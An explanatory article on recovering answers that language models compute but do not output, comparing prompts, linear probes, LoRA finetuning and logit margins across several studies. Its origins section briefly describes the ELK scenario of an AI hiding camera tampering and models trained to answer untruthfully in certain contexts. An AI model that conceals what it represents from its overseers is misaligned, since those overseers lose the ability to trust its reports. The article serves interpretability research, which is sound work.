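# Eliciting answers a language model holds but does not give: prompting, linear probes and lightweight finetuning

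## What it means for a model to hold an answer it does not give

A language model sometimes answers a question wrongly even though its internal computations contain the information needed for the right answer. The three main ways of getting that answer are changing the prompt, reading the model's internal states with a small classifier, and retraining a small part of the model.

For example, a model asked to count a row of 23 letters "m" answers "20", though it counts rows of 20, 50 and 80 correctly. To get those right, it has to tell the rows apart, so something in it tracks length at least roughly. The wrong answer alone does not show whether it tracks length precisely enough to tell 23 from 20.

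The "20" is an invented example of a real pattern. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, to count the letters in rows of up to 100 identical letters. Accuracy was high when the correct count was a common number, such as a multiple of ten, and zero for most other counts. They attribute this to the model's prior, its tendency to favour outputs that are common in text, whatever the question. If the model does not give the correct 23 by default, but someone can recover it from the model's internal states or output probabilities, then 23 is a latent answer.

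### From question to answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every vector, partly using the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) runs its experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers each.

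The answer starts from the last token of the prompt. After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state at that position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the token with the highest logit, appends it to the text and runs again to get the next token. Under other settings, it draws each token at random in proportion to its probability.

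The right answer can be lost at any point along this route. The model may never compute it, in which case there is nothing to recover. Or it may compute the count over the row of letters but not pass it to the last position, where the model produces its answer. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) followed the hidden state at the last position through four open models on 2,256 factual questions, and found that the answer a model was about to give became readable rather abruptly. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Rana could identify the coming answer from the state for 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15. One possible reason, which Rana did not test, is that the answer only reaches the last position at that depth.

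Later in the computation, the final hidden state may carry the right count while the conversion to logits still favours a common token. The gap can be small. If a model gives the common token "20" a logit of 5.0 and the correct "23" a logit of 4.6, with every other token far lower, softmax turns these into probabilities of about 60% and 40%. Greedy decoding outputs "20" every time, and a reader who sees only the text cannot tell that "23" was close.

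A model can even give the wrong answer after spelling out the right one. Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3 to decode "jogjefm", a word with each letter shifted one place forward in the alphabet. The model correctly listed the decoded letters, i-n-f-i-d-e-l, but then gave the word as "infield". The correct word starts with the token "inf", but the model chose the more likely token "in" and continued with "field".

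### Prompts, probes and LoRA

Prompting changes only the input, so it requires no access to the model's internals. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, added the words "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to their questions. That instruction doesn't explain how to count, so if it raises accuracy, the model already had the means to count better. A prompt with worked examples provides weaker evidence, since the examples may also show the model how to do the task.

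A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to predict a label, with the model itself unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the tool its name in work on image networks and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system. The formula is

softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the hidden state, W is a matrix with one row for each possible label, and b holds one further number per label. Training adjusts W and b and nothing else. For a yes/no label the whole thing comes down to a single direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far h lies along it. On states the size of Qwen's, such a probe has 3,585 numbers to fit. A probe that chooses among the counts from 1 to 100 has 358,500, and with a few thousand training examples it can easily fit accidents of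 the training set. A successful probe also leaves the model's behaviour where it was: the researcher reads "23" and the model goes on printing "20".

Finetuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheap form of it, low-rank adaptation, which freezes a weight matrix W of the model (a different matrix from the probe's W) and adds to it the product of two small trainable matrices:

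W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is a small number such as 8, and α is a constant that sets the scale of the change. If W takes in 4,096 numbers and outputs 4,096, then with r = 8, A reduces the input to 8 numbers and B expands those back to 4,096. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged before the first training step. A and B each hold 8 × 4,096 numbers, for a total of 65,536, or about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. That is still ample room to store the answers to a few hundred questions, so a small number of trained parameters does not prove that the model learned little.

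### Judging an answer and producing one

The usual metric for probes is the AUC, which many papers write as AUROC. It is the probability that a random correct item gets a higher score than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct answer has the higher score in five (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

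This calculation does not use a cut-off. With the same probe and the same AUC, accepting every answer that scores above 0.5 gets three of the five verdicts right, while lowering the cut-off to 0.3 gets four right. A high AUC thus means that the scores rank the answers well, even if no one has found the right cut-off.

The choice of pairs to count also matters. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether the correctness of a model's final answer could be predicted early in its reasoning. Once the comparison accounted for question difficulty, hidden states added little across different questions, but they still separated a right from a wrong answer to the same question. An AUC over mixed questions can partly measure how hard the questions are, which is one reason some researchers define a model's knowledge by pairs of answers to a single question.

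AUC measures verification, which means judging a supplied answer, whereas generation means producing one. A guesser has a one in two chance of being right on a yes/no judgement, but only one in a hundred when producing a count between 1 and 100. Rana gave models the same factual questions in open form and as multiple choice with four options, and counted a multiple-choice answer as correct only if the model picked the right option in at least three of four orderings. Of the questions they had answered wrongly in open form, Llama-3.1-8B got 60% right as multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B 54% and Gemma-2-9B 52%. The much smaller Llama-3.2-1B got 6%, hardly more than the 5% expected from guessing independently in each ordering.

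A model can recognise many answers that it fails to produce. Similarly, a probe that judges answers well can yield an answer only if something else supplies the candidates.

### Three meanings of "the model knows"

The sentence "the model knows that there are 23 letters" can stand for three claims, each with its own test:

- The model outputs "23" under some prompt.
- A simple function of its hidden states, such as a linear probe, predicts 23.
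- A little training is enough to make the model output "23".

A model can give a wrong answer even when the correct one is readable from its activations. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on trials where the model had output the wrong one of about fifty candidate values, a linear probe on the final layer predicted the correct value 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

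A probe can also succeed where the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio trained probes on a handwritten-digit classifier before training the classifier itself. Its random layers reduced the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. The network had no knowledge of digits in any ordinary sense, but it transformed the image into a form that made the probe's own learning easier.

Even in a trained model, a readable answer may have no effect on the output. To test this, Rana averaged the hidden states of the questions that had received each answer, then shifted the state of each wrongly answered question by the difference between the right answer's average and the wrong one's. Late in the network, this made the models give the right answer in 83% to 97% of cases, against 2% to 4% for random shifts of the same size. Before the layer at which readability jumps, the shift corrected at most 1% of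 errors, although Rana could already read 28% to 35% of answers one layer before the jump, well above chance. At that layer, Rana was mostly reading the answer the model was going to give, right or wrong, whereas a latent answer is a second, weaker signal in the same state.

Training can succeed where a probe fails. In the counting experiment, Zhang and colleagues' probes fell to about 0% on answers that did not occur in their training data, while finetuning a single layer produced a large gain on answers that were also absent from training. But success after training is also ambiguous, because the model may have come to use an ability it already had (elicitation) or gained one it lacked (teaching).

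Success with a prompt that contains no hint about the task is the strongest evidence the three tests can provide, because it requires no further training. A prompt's failure proves little, since another wording might have worked. Probes and finetuning can reach answers that no prompt brings out, but their results need controls before they count as evidence about the original model.

### Origins of the problem

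The phrase "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a problem statement that the Alignment Research Center published in December 2021. It describes an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. If a plan involves tampering with the camera, the picture looks fine, yet the AI must represent the tampering to predict the picture. Training the AI on questions that humans can check does not guarantee an honest report, because a system that predicts what a human would believe gives the same answers to those questions as one that reports what it represents. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves in a formal model that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even with perfect feedback. "Latent"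 in ELK means hidden from the people who ask, whereas anyone can count 23 letters, so researchers can use such counting tasks to check whether a method recovers the right answer.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built the first unsupervised probes for this purpose. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), attaches "Yes" and "No" to each question and fits a probe, without labels, to the hidden states of the two versions. The probe is trained to give probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that add up to one without both being 0.5, by minimising (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction that balanced the two options, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Adding a prefix of wrongly answered questions cut the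 accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not reduce the accuracy of CCS on that model (82.1% before, 83.8% after). Later results were less favourable. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the objection that the direction CCS finds may be some other prominent feature of the text. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, compared probes on models that they had trained to err in certain contexts. CCS recovered 54% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, while a probe trained with labels on the same pairs recovered 75%.

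## Three methods tried on the same errors

Mallen and colleagues had to train their models to err, while Zhang and colleagues studied errors that Llama 3 8B already makes. They tried a changed prompt, a linear probe and LoRA on the same three tasks. The changed prompt helped a lot on two of the tasks, LoRA helped on all three, and the probe failed. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model already computes the information it needs for the right answers. The prompting result supports this for part of the improvement, but the rest came only with finetuning and has more than one possible explanation.

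The idea that common outputs can mislead a model predates the study. McCoy and Griffiths, two of its four authors, had earlier helped show that GPT-4 struggled with counting, shift ciphers and linear functions, although people find such tasks easy. They attributed these failures to a conflict between the task and next-word prediction, which the model had learned to do. It remained unclear whether a model in such cases never computes the right answer, or computes it and then outputs something more common.

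### The tasks

Zhang and colleagues chose three tasks on which they expected the prior to mislead the model, and called them prior-dominated:

- **Counting:** The model counts a row of identical letters. For a row of 23, the right reply is "There are 23 letters in the list."
- **Shift cipher:** The model decodes a word with shifted letters, as in the earlier example of "jogjefm" for "infidel".
- **Acronyms:** The model joins the first letters of a list of words. "Clotted outcast maestro parrots outlast subzero ennoble" gives COMPOSE.

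A simple rule determines the answer in each case, so how common the answer is in text should not matter. The prior may even help with COMPOSE, which is a common word. It can do more harm when the initials spell a rare word that resembles a common one.

They added two tasks on which they expected the prior to have little influence. One was multiplication with the numbers written in words, such as FOUR HUNDRED FORTY-SEVEN times EIGHT HUNDRED TWENTY-FOUR, which is 368,328. Almost all six-digit numbers are rare in text, so no common answer competes with the right one. The other was writing out letters, such as k four times, separated by spaces. This also requires the model to count, but the output contains no number.

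### Locating the prior with the logit lens

Zhang and colleagues measured the prior by having the model guess an answer without seeing the input, such as the length of a row that the prompt left out. The logits show how the model ranks the candidate answers before it has any evidence. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes another method for ciphers, using prompts that contain random strings instead of encrypted text. None of the 26 possible shifts fits a random string better than another, so a steady preference for some shifts has to come from the model. This is a prior over shifts, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured one over decoded words. Either prior can make a model fail at a cipher, by leading it to apply a familiar shift or write a familiar word.

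The next step was to look for the prior inside the network. Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer, as if the computation ended there:

z_ℓ = U h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, and U is the matrix that normally converts the final hidden state into logits. Some researchers also apply the model's final normalization, a rescaling step, before multiplying by U. Unlike a probe, the lens requires no training, so it cannot overfit.

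Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked Llama-3.2-1B how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples, and the model answered "8". Venkatesh then used the lens to see which number from 1 to 19 ranked highest at each of the 16 layers. Going into layer 14 it was "12", and it was still "12" after the attention step, which draws on earlier tokens. After the layer's MLP, which processes each token's vector separately, it was "8". The correct "10" stayed among the top five candidates from there to the end but never overtook "8". Switching off that MLP changed the model's answer, so the MLP helps produce the "8", but the "12" that ranked highest before it was also wrong.

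Zhang and colleagues ran the lens on all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B with ordinary questions. They compared the resulting ranking of answers with the prior's ranking using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. They calculated one correlation per layer for each of 10,000 cipher questions, then the share of questions on which the correlation was positive and statistically significant (p < 0.05).

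Most layers correlated with the prior either on every question or on none. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that some layers do not focus on the prior, and that the model's knowledge of the right answer might be separable from it.

The measurement doesn't support so strong a reading. When the ranking is long, even a tiny correlation can be statistically significant, and with 10,000 candidates about 0.02 is enough. A layer that correlates only weakly with the prior on every question would therefore count as 100%, the same as a layer that follows it closely.

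The lens is also unreliable in early layers. In Llama-3.2-1B it produced no numbers before layer 13, but Venkatesh could decode the list's length with a probe from layer 1 onward. A layer that shows no correlation with the prior may therefore hold its information in a form that the output matrix cannot decode.

### Accuracy with prompting and LoRA

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on an answer-held-out split, in which none of the answers to the validation questions appear in the training data. The table gives their results in per cent, with standard errors.

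| Task | Original model | Added instruction | LoRA on all layers | LoRA on the best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 11.5 ± 1.4 | 49.2 ± 2.2 | 37.5 ± 2.1 | 72.3 ± 2.0 |
| Shift cipher | 31.9 ± 1.0 | 34.5 ± 1.1 | 99.2 ± 0.2 | 99.4 ± 0.2 |
| Acronyms | 12.8 ± 1.1 | 46.3 ± 1.6 | 97.5 ± 0.5 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |

Adding the instruction not to rely on prior knowledge more than quadrupled accuracy on counting and more than tripled it on acronyms. On counting, it even beat LoRA applied to all layers. On the cipher, accuracy rose by only 2.6 points, which could be due to chance.

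The instruction contains no information about how to do the task, so how much it helps is relevant to whether the model already had the answers. On counting, the instruction alone gained 38 points, compared with 61 for single-layer LoRA. The gains were 34 and 87 points on acronyms, and 3 and 68 on the cipher.

When the instruction works, it may do so by leading the model to write out more steps before it answers, rather than by suppressing the prior. That would still be elicitation, since the model would be using a skill it has, but it would not show that the right answer was in the hidden states before the model began to write.

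For LoRA, Zhang and colleagues trained on 2,000 to 8,000 sequences for 50 epochs. They applied LoRA to the attention modules and MLPs, with a rank of 8, an α of 16, a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.01. They processed two sequences at a time and updated the weights after every eight batches, so each update used 16 sequences and training took between 6,250 and 25,000 updates. The method is lightweight in that it trains few parameters and needs only one A100 GPU, but it goes through each example 50 times.

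LoRA on a single layer did better than LoRA on all layers, most clearly on counting, even though it trains only one thirty-second as many parameters. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower all-layer score of 37.5% to overfitting. They got the best results from the earlier layers.

If the standard errors come from the usual formula for a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), there were about 500 validation questions for counting, 950 for acronyms and 2,000 for the cipher. The counting questions are not fully independent, because the rows had at most 100 letters and some of those lengths were in the training data, so many validation questions must have shared an answer. A model that can count 23 k's can probably count 23 m's as well, so the uncertainty about accuracy on new counts is larger than two points.

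### Why the probe fell to zero

The probe's success depended on how Zhang and colleagues split the data. With a random split, where the same answers appear in both training and validation, the probe improved accuracy significantly. With the answer-held-out split, its accuracy started at the level of random guessing and fell steadily to 0% during training. They concluded that probing does not reliably decode the model's knowledge on such tasks, because the probe can memorize.

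The fall to 0% has a simpler cause, which would operate even if the hidden states contained the right count. A probe that chooses among counts computes a score z_c for each count c, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities p_c. Training minimises the loss L = −log p_y, where y is the correct count. The derivatives are:

∂L/∂z_c = p_c − 1 if c is the correct count

∂L/∂z_c = p_c if c is any other count

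Training lowers a score when its derivative is positive and raises it when the derivative is negative. If the count 23 occurs only in the validation data, it is never the correct count in training, so its derivative is positive on every example and each update lowers its score. The probe therefore learns never to answer "23". On a validation set made up entirely of such counts, the expected accuracy is 0%.

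LoRA has less of this handicap. The model's output matrix already contains a row for the token "23", learned in its original training, and LoRA on attention and MLPs does not change that row. Some of the same pressure remains, since finetuning never rewards the model for outputting "23", and this may partly explain why LoRA on all layers did badly on counting. But a held-out word such as "infidel" consists of pieces that also occur in other words, so training is less likely to suppress them. That would fit the near-perfect scores on the cipher and acronyms, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

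A fairer probe for counting would predict a number instead of choosing a class:

n̂ = w·h + b

This probe has a single weight vector w, so it can place 23 between 22 and 24 without being trained on a row of 23. Venkatesh tested a probe of this type on lists of 3 to 15 repeated words, with one prompt for each length. Each length was left out in turn and predicted by a probe trained on the other twelve. In Llama-3.2-1B, the predictions explained over 99% of the variance at every layer after the embedding (the initial conversion of tokens into vectors), although the model's own answer for the list of ten was wrong.

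In these prompts the number of repeated words determines the prompt's length, so the probe may be detecting the last token's position rather than the count. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies a task with less of this problem, counting how often a letter occurs in a word, and reports that the models encode the count early and suppress it in late layers. Length could still help a probe there, because longer words tend to contain more of any given letter.

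In the most thorough test of this kind, reported in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven models lists of 3 to 15 different items. They trained probes to predict the list's length from the hidden state at the answer position. When the model's own answer was wrong, the probe's prediction, rounded to the nearest whole number, was still right in 85% to 96% of cases. Always guessing the most common true length among those errors would have been right in 11% to 26% of cases.

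They also trained probes to predict the number the model was about to output, and these were right in only 40% to 76% of the same cases. Rana's readings of factual answers mostly picked up the answer the model was going to give, but for list lengths, the correct number was easier to read than the wrong one the model was about to output.

When Ait Hou and colleagues tested probes on lengths missing from the training data, the probes could predict those within the trained range but not those beyond it. So testing a number-predicting probe on held-out answers is reasonable if the missing counts lie between known ones, and much harder if they are all above the known ones.

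A probe that chooses among classes can also work, as long as every class occurs in training. *RepProbe* (2026) tests one on models that count repeated actions in videos. After training on 1,000 labelled clips, the probe chose among the counts from 1 to 20 far more accurately than the model, whose answers followed a prior over numbers. The probe used the same hidden state from which the model produces the first token of its answer. Like the probe, the model's output matrix is a linear map, so the probe needed no kind of computation that the model's last step lacks.

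These results weaken the inference from the failed probe, but they don't show that Llama 3 8B can tell a row of 23 from a row of 20. Venkatesh stopped at 15, as did Ait Hou and colleagues, while the rows in the original study went up to 100. Precision may well decline with length. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that a linear readout recovered a running count in six open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. In all six, however, the readout at the last layer became less accurate as the count rose.

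### Two attempts at steering

Zhang and colleagues also tried steering, which changes a model's hidden state along a chosen direction while the model computes its answer. If the prior corresponded to a single direction, removing that direction should have allowed the model to give the right answers.

The first attempt used a direction that other researchers had found to control whether a model relies on its prompt or on what it learned in training. If a prompt states that the capital of France is London, moving the hidden state along this direction affects whether the model answers "London" or "Paris". Moving the hidden state at layer 16 gave an accuracy of 9.5% on counting and 3.9% on acronyms, both below the original model's. Moving it by other amounts only lowered accuracy.

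They then estimated a direction for token frequency from a sample of the web-text collection C4 and removed it at the last layer. Accuracy rose from the original 11.5% to 19.8% on counting and fell from the original 12.8% to 6.7% on acronyms. They count this as a failure too, which fits the acronym result better than the counting result.

They concluded from this that the prior is encoded in a complex way that linear methods such as steering cannot undo. Two directions are weak evidence for such a general claim. For instance, general token frequency differs from a preference for "20" over "23" when answering a counting question.

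Ait Hou and colleagues had more success with steering. They shifted hidden states using the averages for each list length, much as Rana did with factual answers, and at best corrected 28% to 43% of the targeted errors in three models. But in Gemma 2 27B, steering also reduced accuracy from 100% to 35% on a control set that the model had answered correctly.

### Did finetuning reveal the answers or teach the task?

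None of the validation answers occurred in training, so the finetuned model cannot have memorized them, but it could have learned a procedure for producing them. "Infidel" may be missing from the training data, but the model could still learn from thousands of other words that j stands for i and o for n, and there are only 26 such pairs. Taking the first letter of each word is an even shorter rule. A model that learned either rule from scratch during finetuning would do well on new answers even if it did not hold them beforehand.

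The best evidence that the model already knew the cipher's rule comes from its mistakes. In the example described earlier, it decoded every letter of "infidel" correctly and then wrote "infield", so it was clearly able to decode that word. One example does not show how many of the errors were like this, and the original model's accuracy of 31.9% shows only that it could apply the rule some of the time.

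The multiplication and letter-writing tasks were meant to help with this problem. If finetuning mostly taught the model to do tasks, it should have helped as much on these as on the prior-dominated tasks. It did help, but significantly less, and the pattern was the same for LoRA on all layers. Zhang and colleagues infer that finetuning partly teaches the task and partly removes the influence of the prior.

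This comparison supports them less if some of the tasks are easier to learn than others, which is probably the case. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes many steps with carrying, while forming an acronym takes one step per word. A few thousand examples might teach a model to form acronyms but not to multiply, even if it could do neither at the start. Letter-writing is a closer match for counting, since both require keeping track of a number.

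Zhang and colleagues tried multiplication prompts with digits, capitals and lowercase words, and kept capitals because the original model did best with them. They call this the most conservative version, and it does guard against overstating the gain on multiplication. But their argument depends on that gain being small, and a higher starting score leaves less room for improvement.

The remaining argument concerns the errors that survive finetuning. The original model did well on multiples of ten and badly on the numbers in between. After finetuning, this difference disappeared, and accuracy instead declined as the rows got longer. This shows that the prior no longer dominates the answers. But a model that had only just learned to count would probably also do worse on long rows and no better on multiples of ten, so the pattern does not show whether finetuning elicited an existing ability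 or taught a new one.

Choosing the best layer may have inflated the single-layer results slightly. The table reports validation accuracies, and its single-layer column shows whichever layer performed best. The implementation appendix mentions no third set of questions for choosing the layer. If all 32 layers were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, with a standard error of two points, the best score would be about four points too high on average. Correcting for that would lower the 72.3% on counting to about 68%, still far above 37.5%. Selection therefore can't explain the main result, but it does make the exact number less certain.

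In other models, counting errors do seem to involve information that fails to reach the output. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, retrained only the 36,864 parameters in the output matrix rows that belong to digits. This gave 60.7% to 100% accuracy on four tasks when the model had to choose among digits, but 0% when it generated text freely. LoRA on part of the attention modules, with 7.67 million parameters, reached 83.1% in free generation. Garcia concludes that the model represents the count but cannot convert it into the right token. The digit-row result supports this, since those rows can only use information already in the final hidden state. As in the study of Llama 3, however, LoRA may have taught the model something new, since it trained many more parameters.

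An experiment without finetuning avoids that doubt. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* describes replacing the hidden states of the last eight to twelve items in a sequence with those from another sequence, while leaving the text unchanged. If the model uses these states to count, it should carry on from the other sequence's number. The transfer was exact in 10 of 13 trials with gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 with gemma-4-26b and 7 of 18 with gpt-oss-120b. Substituting states with the same count changed nothing. These models therefore keep a count that affects their answers, though it could not always be transferred exactly.

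### Other models make different errors

Zhang and colleagues studied a single model, and not all models share its tendency to answer in multiples of ten. Ait Hou and colleagues gave several models identical prompts and found different patterns of error. When a list's length was odd, Qwen 2.5 32B tended to answer with a nearby even number. It was right on every list of ten items but on only 5% of lists of eleven. OLMo 2 32B's wrong answers clustered on a few mid-range numbers. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong on lists of common words, its answer was too low 99% of the time.

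Some of these habits look like a prior over numbers. Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B both turn odd lengths into even ones. But a correction that works on one model may fail on another, even when both make the same mistake. Ait Hou and colleagues developed an intervention on Qwen that multiplies the output of a late MLP by −0.5. It corrected about 20% of such errors in Qwen but only 5.5% in Gemma. Even in Qwen, it fixed 84 answers and made 182 correct ones wrong.

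## Checking whether the answer is already in the output probabilities

Before training a probe or a LoRA, a researcher can check whether the right answer already shows in the model's output scores. In the invented example of the 23-letter row, the logit of "20" is only 0.4 higher than that of "23". If the lead is 3.0 on rows that do have 20 letters, the difference suggests that the model can tell those rows from the 23-letter one, even though it answers "20" for both.

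This check comes first because it needs no training and no access to hidden states. An API that returns scores for only the 20 most likely tokens is usually enough. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters judge their own solutions to maths problems, and ranked the solutions by the probability of "YES". Using only the top 20 tokens changed the AUC by less than 0.0001.

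### Margin, offset and threshold

The check is simplest for questions with two possible answers. The margin of an item x is the difference between the two logits:

m(x) = z_YES − z_NO

It equals log p(YES) − log p(NO), because softmax divides both probabilities by the same total. A model that has to choose between the two words answers YES when the margin is above zero and NO when it is below. The procedure has four steps:

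1. Compute the margin for every item in a set with known answers.
2. Calculate the AUC of the margins. Items whose right answer is YES should score higher than those whose right answer is NO.
3. Calculate the threshold offset, the mean margin divided by the standard deviation of the margins. With equal numbers of YES and NO items, it should be near zero.
4. Fit one threshold τ on some of the items and test it on the others, answering YES when m(x) > τ. Items that resemble each other, such as problems with the same logical structure, should stay on the same side of the split.

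Suppose three valid conclusions get margins of 3.8, 3.4 and 2.7, and three invalid ones get 3.0, 2.4 and 2.1. All six margins are positive, so the model answers YES every time and is right three times. But the valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, which gives an AUC of 0.89. The mean margin is 2.9 and the standard deviation is 0.58, so the offset is +5.0. A threshold of 2.5 classifies five of the six correctly. No threshold can classify all six correctly, because the invalid conclusion at 3.0 is above the valid one at 2.7. The 2.5 threshold was chosen by looking at these same six items, so step 4 tests the threshold on others.

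Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the same two quantities under the names of sensitivity and criterion. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas, in which H is the share of YES items that get a YES, FA is the share of NO items that get one, and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

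If a model always answers YES, H and FA are both 1, so z is infinite and the formulas cannot be used. Margins avoid this problem because they still differ from item to item.

An answer can have several spellings, and its place in the prompt can affect its score. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of each answer with and without a leading space, and averages the margin over both orders of the options. It also excludes from statistical comparisons any condition in which a model puts less than 30% of its probability on the two answer words. Adding up spellings can count unrelated words if the matching rule is too loose. Under a naive rule, Gulati and Wunder found 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 that match "NO", including "not" and "November", though exact matching changed the AUC in their data by about 0.001 at most.

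### A model that always answers YES

In their September 2026 preprint *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli applied this kind of check to Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters. They started from 600 logic problems, made by writing each of 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas. The model reads a numbered list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and must answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows.

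Each of the 600 problems appears once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differs by a single edit, which makes 1,200 items. Of the 600 edits, 527 switch the conclusion between positive and negative, 46 replace part of it with something else from the premises, and 27 swap two parts of it. One of these swaps changes the conclusion that the application builds and the module counts as tested to the conclusion that the module builds and the application counts as tested.

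Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 items, so its accuracy was 50%. It also answered YES to 503 more false conclusions, generated by fixed rules rather than a language model. Changing the order of the options made no difference. Negating the question, which reverses every right answer, lowered accuracy to 38%.

The margins still ranked the conclusions well, with an AUC of 0.887. They were all positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold on 29 of the structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose to 81.0%. The threshold was about 2.93, so the corrected rule accepts a conclusion only if the model gives YES at least about 19 times the probability of NO. Using the median of all the margins as the threshold also gave 81.0%. This requires no labelled items, only the knowledge that half of the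 conclusions are valid.

A linear probe trained on the hidden states of layer 18 did better still. It reached an AUC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%, again on structures that were not in its training data.

The 81.0% is about the most that this ranking allows. If the margins of valid and invalid items both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the best accuracy on a balanced set is

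Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.887 gives 80%, and the probe's 0.964 gives 90%. The fitted threshold therefore recovers nearly everything that the margins contain, and the remaining nine points require a better ranking.

Not all of this is logical inference, since a false conclusion can look implausible on its own. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them. For conclusions that a rule had negated, it reached 0.933 without any premises. The premises mattered a great deal only when the false conclusion used the same words in different roles (0.592 without them, 0.915 with them).

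They report this control for probes but not for the margin, and much of the margin's 0.887 may also come from plausibility. Reversed conclusions, which resemble the negated ones, make up 88% of the edits in the main set. The experiment does show that the output scores distinguish true from false conclusions when the answers do not, but it is weaker evidence that the model had worked out the logic.

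### Three explanations and the repairs they predict

When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible explanations by comparing the margin with a probe:

| Explanation | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Predicted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | One fitted threshold, or a prompt that shifts the margins |
| Readout that misses the information | Near 0.5 | High | Only methods that use the model's internal states |
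| Information absent | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | None |

The margin between the YES and NO logits is closely comparable to a linear probe because both are linear functions of a hidden state. The margin equals u·h, where h is the final hidden state after normalization and u is the output matrix's row for YES minus its row for NO. It works like a probe whose weights come from the model's original training. A trained probe has to outperform the margin to show that access to the model's hidden states adds anything.

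The table makes the predictions look stricter than they are. A new prompt can change what the model computes as well as how it scores the result, so it might help even when the readout misses the information. A low probe AUC means only that no linear probe found the answer in the layers tested.

Qwen3-0.6B's errors come mostly from a wrong threshold, but its readout also misses a little of the information that the probe finds. The probe's AUC is 0.076 higher than the margin's (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.096). Both problems are smaller in larger models of the same family. In the table below, forced choice means picking whichever of the two words has the higher logit, and free-form means letting the model write its reply.

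| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced-choice accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margins above zero | 100% | 46.5% | 53.1% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with one fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

Forced choice reaches 94.3% on the 8B model with no fitting, so the rise from 84.8% to 94.2% that Villuri and colleagues credit to the fitted threshold comes from reading the scores instead of the text. Only the smallest model needed its threshold corrected.

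The probe still has a small advantage at 4B. It was right on 52 (63.4%) of the 82 items that the model answered wrongly in free form. But its overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 items that the model had right.

### How prompts move the threshold

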